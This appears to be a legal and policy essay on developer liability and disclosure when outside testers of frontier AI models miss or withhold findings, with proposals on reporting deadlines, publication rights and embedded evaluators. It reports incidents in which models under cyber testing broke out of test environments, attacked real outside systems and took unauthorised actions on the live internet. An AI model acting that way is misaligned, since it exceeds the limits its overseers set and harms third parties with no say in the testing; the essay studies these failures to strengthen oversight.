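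Even when an agent acts against the principal, the law imputes the agent's knowledge to the principal if this is necessary to protect a third party who dealt with the principal in good faith. It does the same if the principal ratified the agent's conduct or knowingly kept a benefit from it. A customer who bought access to a model after reading a misleading safety report could rely on the good-faith rule. A company that the model hacked probably could not, because it had no dealings with the developer. That seems backwards for AI testing, where much of the danger falls on people who have no contract with the developer.

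### Contractors, research groups and public institutes

A paid contractor is the most likely of these testers to be the developer's agent, though payment alone doesn't make it one. A court would ask whether the developer had the right to direct the work, even if it seldom did so. If Google chose the tests and could tell Irregular how to run them, Irregular was probably its agent for that work, but if Irregular supplied the same standard environment to every customer, it looks more like a seller of equipment. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which suggests loose control but isn't conclusive.

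If Irregular was an agent, a break-in was clearly material to its duties, because containment is part of running a hacking test. The claimant would still have to show that Irregular knew of the break-in or had reason to know. In Anthropic's most serious incident, the model's written reasoning in all four runs identified the target as real. Anyone who read those transcripts had reason to know of the break-in, but a company that only stored them probably did not.

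Imputing the tester's knowledge to the developer helps claimants little when the tester noticed nothing, and an ordinary negligence claim would help them more. Anthropic had access to the transcripts, found three incidents within a day of starting to look, and accepts that both it and its partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. In partial defense, it points out that it looked before any victim complained.

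An independent research group is usually not the developer's agent. METR, for example, reaches its own conclusions and publishes them in its own name. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal" procedures. The companies gave METR some non-public access and free computing for this work, which might affect its independence but did not put it under their control. If METR found a danger and told nobody, a developer would ordinarily have no notice of it.

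The case against treating a developer as knowing what its tester knows is even stronger when the tester is a public institute, which acts for its government. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic could not control AISI's work, so AISI's knowledge of those actions would not have counted as notice to Anthropic until AISI told the company.

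A developer that hands over a model for testing and never asks for the results is in a weaker position, whichever type of tester it uses. A court could find it careless for not asking or, in an extreme case, wilfully blind. The developer would then be liable for its own conduct, so the claimant would not need to rely on agency law.

### Four ways a finding fails to arrive

The phrase "the tester did not report" can describe very different failures, and each leaves the developer in a different legal position.

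- The tester did not notice. There is usually no knowledge to impute, and liability depends on whether somebody should have watched the test more closely. Anthropic's account places its incidents here.

- The tester noticed but did not report. If the tester is an agent, the developer normally has notice anyway. If it is a research group or public institute, the developer does not, unless it learned of the problem some other way.

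- The tester's contract barred it from publishing. The developer may know everything while the public knows nothing. The bar on publication is then no excuse for the developer's failure to act.

- The tester told employees who did not pass it on. Receiving such a warning is normally part of their job, so the developer has notice even if its executives never hear of it. The American consumer product rules take the same approach.

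The evidence from Irregular's tests best fits the first of these failures, at least for Anthropic. For Meta and Google, it is unclear when Irregular noticed and whether anyone at either company could have seen the records earlier. No published evidence shows that a contract delayed the three disclosures or that an employee misplaced a warning.

A remedy for one failure may not fix another. A right to publish does not help a tester that has noticed nothing, and better monitoring achieves little if the person who receives the warning ignores it.

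### Prompt reports to developers and authorities

Anthropic responded to its incidents mainly by improving how testers detect problems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company asks every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Testers should check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, make sure the tasks are solvable, and tell the model what is out of bounds. A live monitor should alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

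Those are sensible measures against a tester failing to notice, but the list sets no deadline for telling Anthropic. A contract could require the tester to tell the developer within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that a model had reached an outside system, and to hand over the logs. The 24 hours should start at suspicion, because a tester that had to be certain first could spend weeks investigating while the victim's passwords remained exposed.

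The same contract should let the tester warn its other customers about a shared fault. Irregular told CNN that Meta's incident involved the "exact same" problem as Anthropic's. A strict confidentiality clause could have forced Irregular to ask Anthropic's permission before warning Meta and Google, even though it needed to tell them only that the test environment was connected to the internet.

If a developer tells a contractor how to run its tests, a claimant can more easily show that the contractor is the developer's agent. Some company lawyers may therefore prefer vague instructions. That would be a mistake, because the developer could still be negligent for supervising the contractor poorly, and it would learn about problems later than it would with closer supervision.

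Letting outside testers report directly to an authority would help when a developer receives a warning and does nothing. The incident-reporting duties in the three American state laws currently fall on developers. A contractor that goes to the authorities on its own may break its contract and lose its customer, and California's whistleblower protection does not cover the contractor.

A tester should be allowed to report to a designated agency if the developer has not confirmed within a few days that it has secured the model and warned any victims. Immediate reporting makes sense when people are in danger or the tester cannot reach the developer. Requiring testers to send every alarm to a regulator would go too far, because hacking tests produce many false alarms, and a developer that expected each one to reach the authorities might give testers less access.

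### Publication rights and the case for confidentiality

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar a tester from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

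Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over full reports but redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic's exception for new evaluators is hard to justify. They may well mishandle confidential material, but Anthropic could address that risk with a right to redact the material, without a right to approve the report.

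There are good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed transcript can teach attackers how to repeat a break-in, and it can expose a victim that has not yet repaired its systems. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations. Developers also worry that people who work inside several companies will carry trade secrets from one to another. Staff may speak more openly to an evaluator who cannot quote them.

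These reasons support withholding details, and sometimes a short delay, but they rarely justify hiding that an incident happened. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, without naming the victims. Moving quickly did lead it to explain the incidents too confidently. It wrote in July that its models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and said that it should have avoided such strong claims. A prompt disclosure should therefore give the established facts and leave the explanation for later.

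METR (2026) shows a workable compromise. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR publicly assessed the redactions. METR also tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see. This kind of review lets an outsider check that a company is not using security as an excuse to remove embarrassing findings, although readers have to trust the outsider.

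### Embedded evaluators since September

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development.

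Anthropic was the first to name an evaluator, choosing the consulting company Accenture in September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture was a poor first choice, however competent its staff.

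METR was a better outside tester. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. The evaluators get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest training run, although METR sets its own priorities within it.

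Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for something to be removed merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

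The right to report a refusal is valuable because others can then tell that something was withheld. The restriction on conversations is still a serious weakness, because whether a company knew of a danger often depends on what its staff noticed and whom they told, and an evaluator may be able to learn this only by talking to them. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its hacking incidents is less restrictive on this point, since it lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

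Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff need clear written permission to speak to embedded evaluators, or many will say as little as possible.

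Embedding a tester also affects whether its knowledge counts as the developer's. Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. A court could therefore impute Goodfire's knowledge to OpenAI more easily than Apollo's or METR's. Agreements with the independent evaluators should require immediate private warnings as well as public reports, since a report that appears after four months is too late for a company whose systems a model has just entered.

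Embedded evaluators could have caught the break-ins in Irregular's tests if they had access to the test transcripts, but probably not if they were confined to one training run. Anthropic admitted in August that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Preparing transcripts for METR led Anthropic to discover the January incident. Evaluators inside a developer therefore also need the logs from its contractors' tests, and the contracts with those testers have to allow this access.
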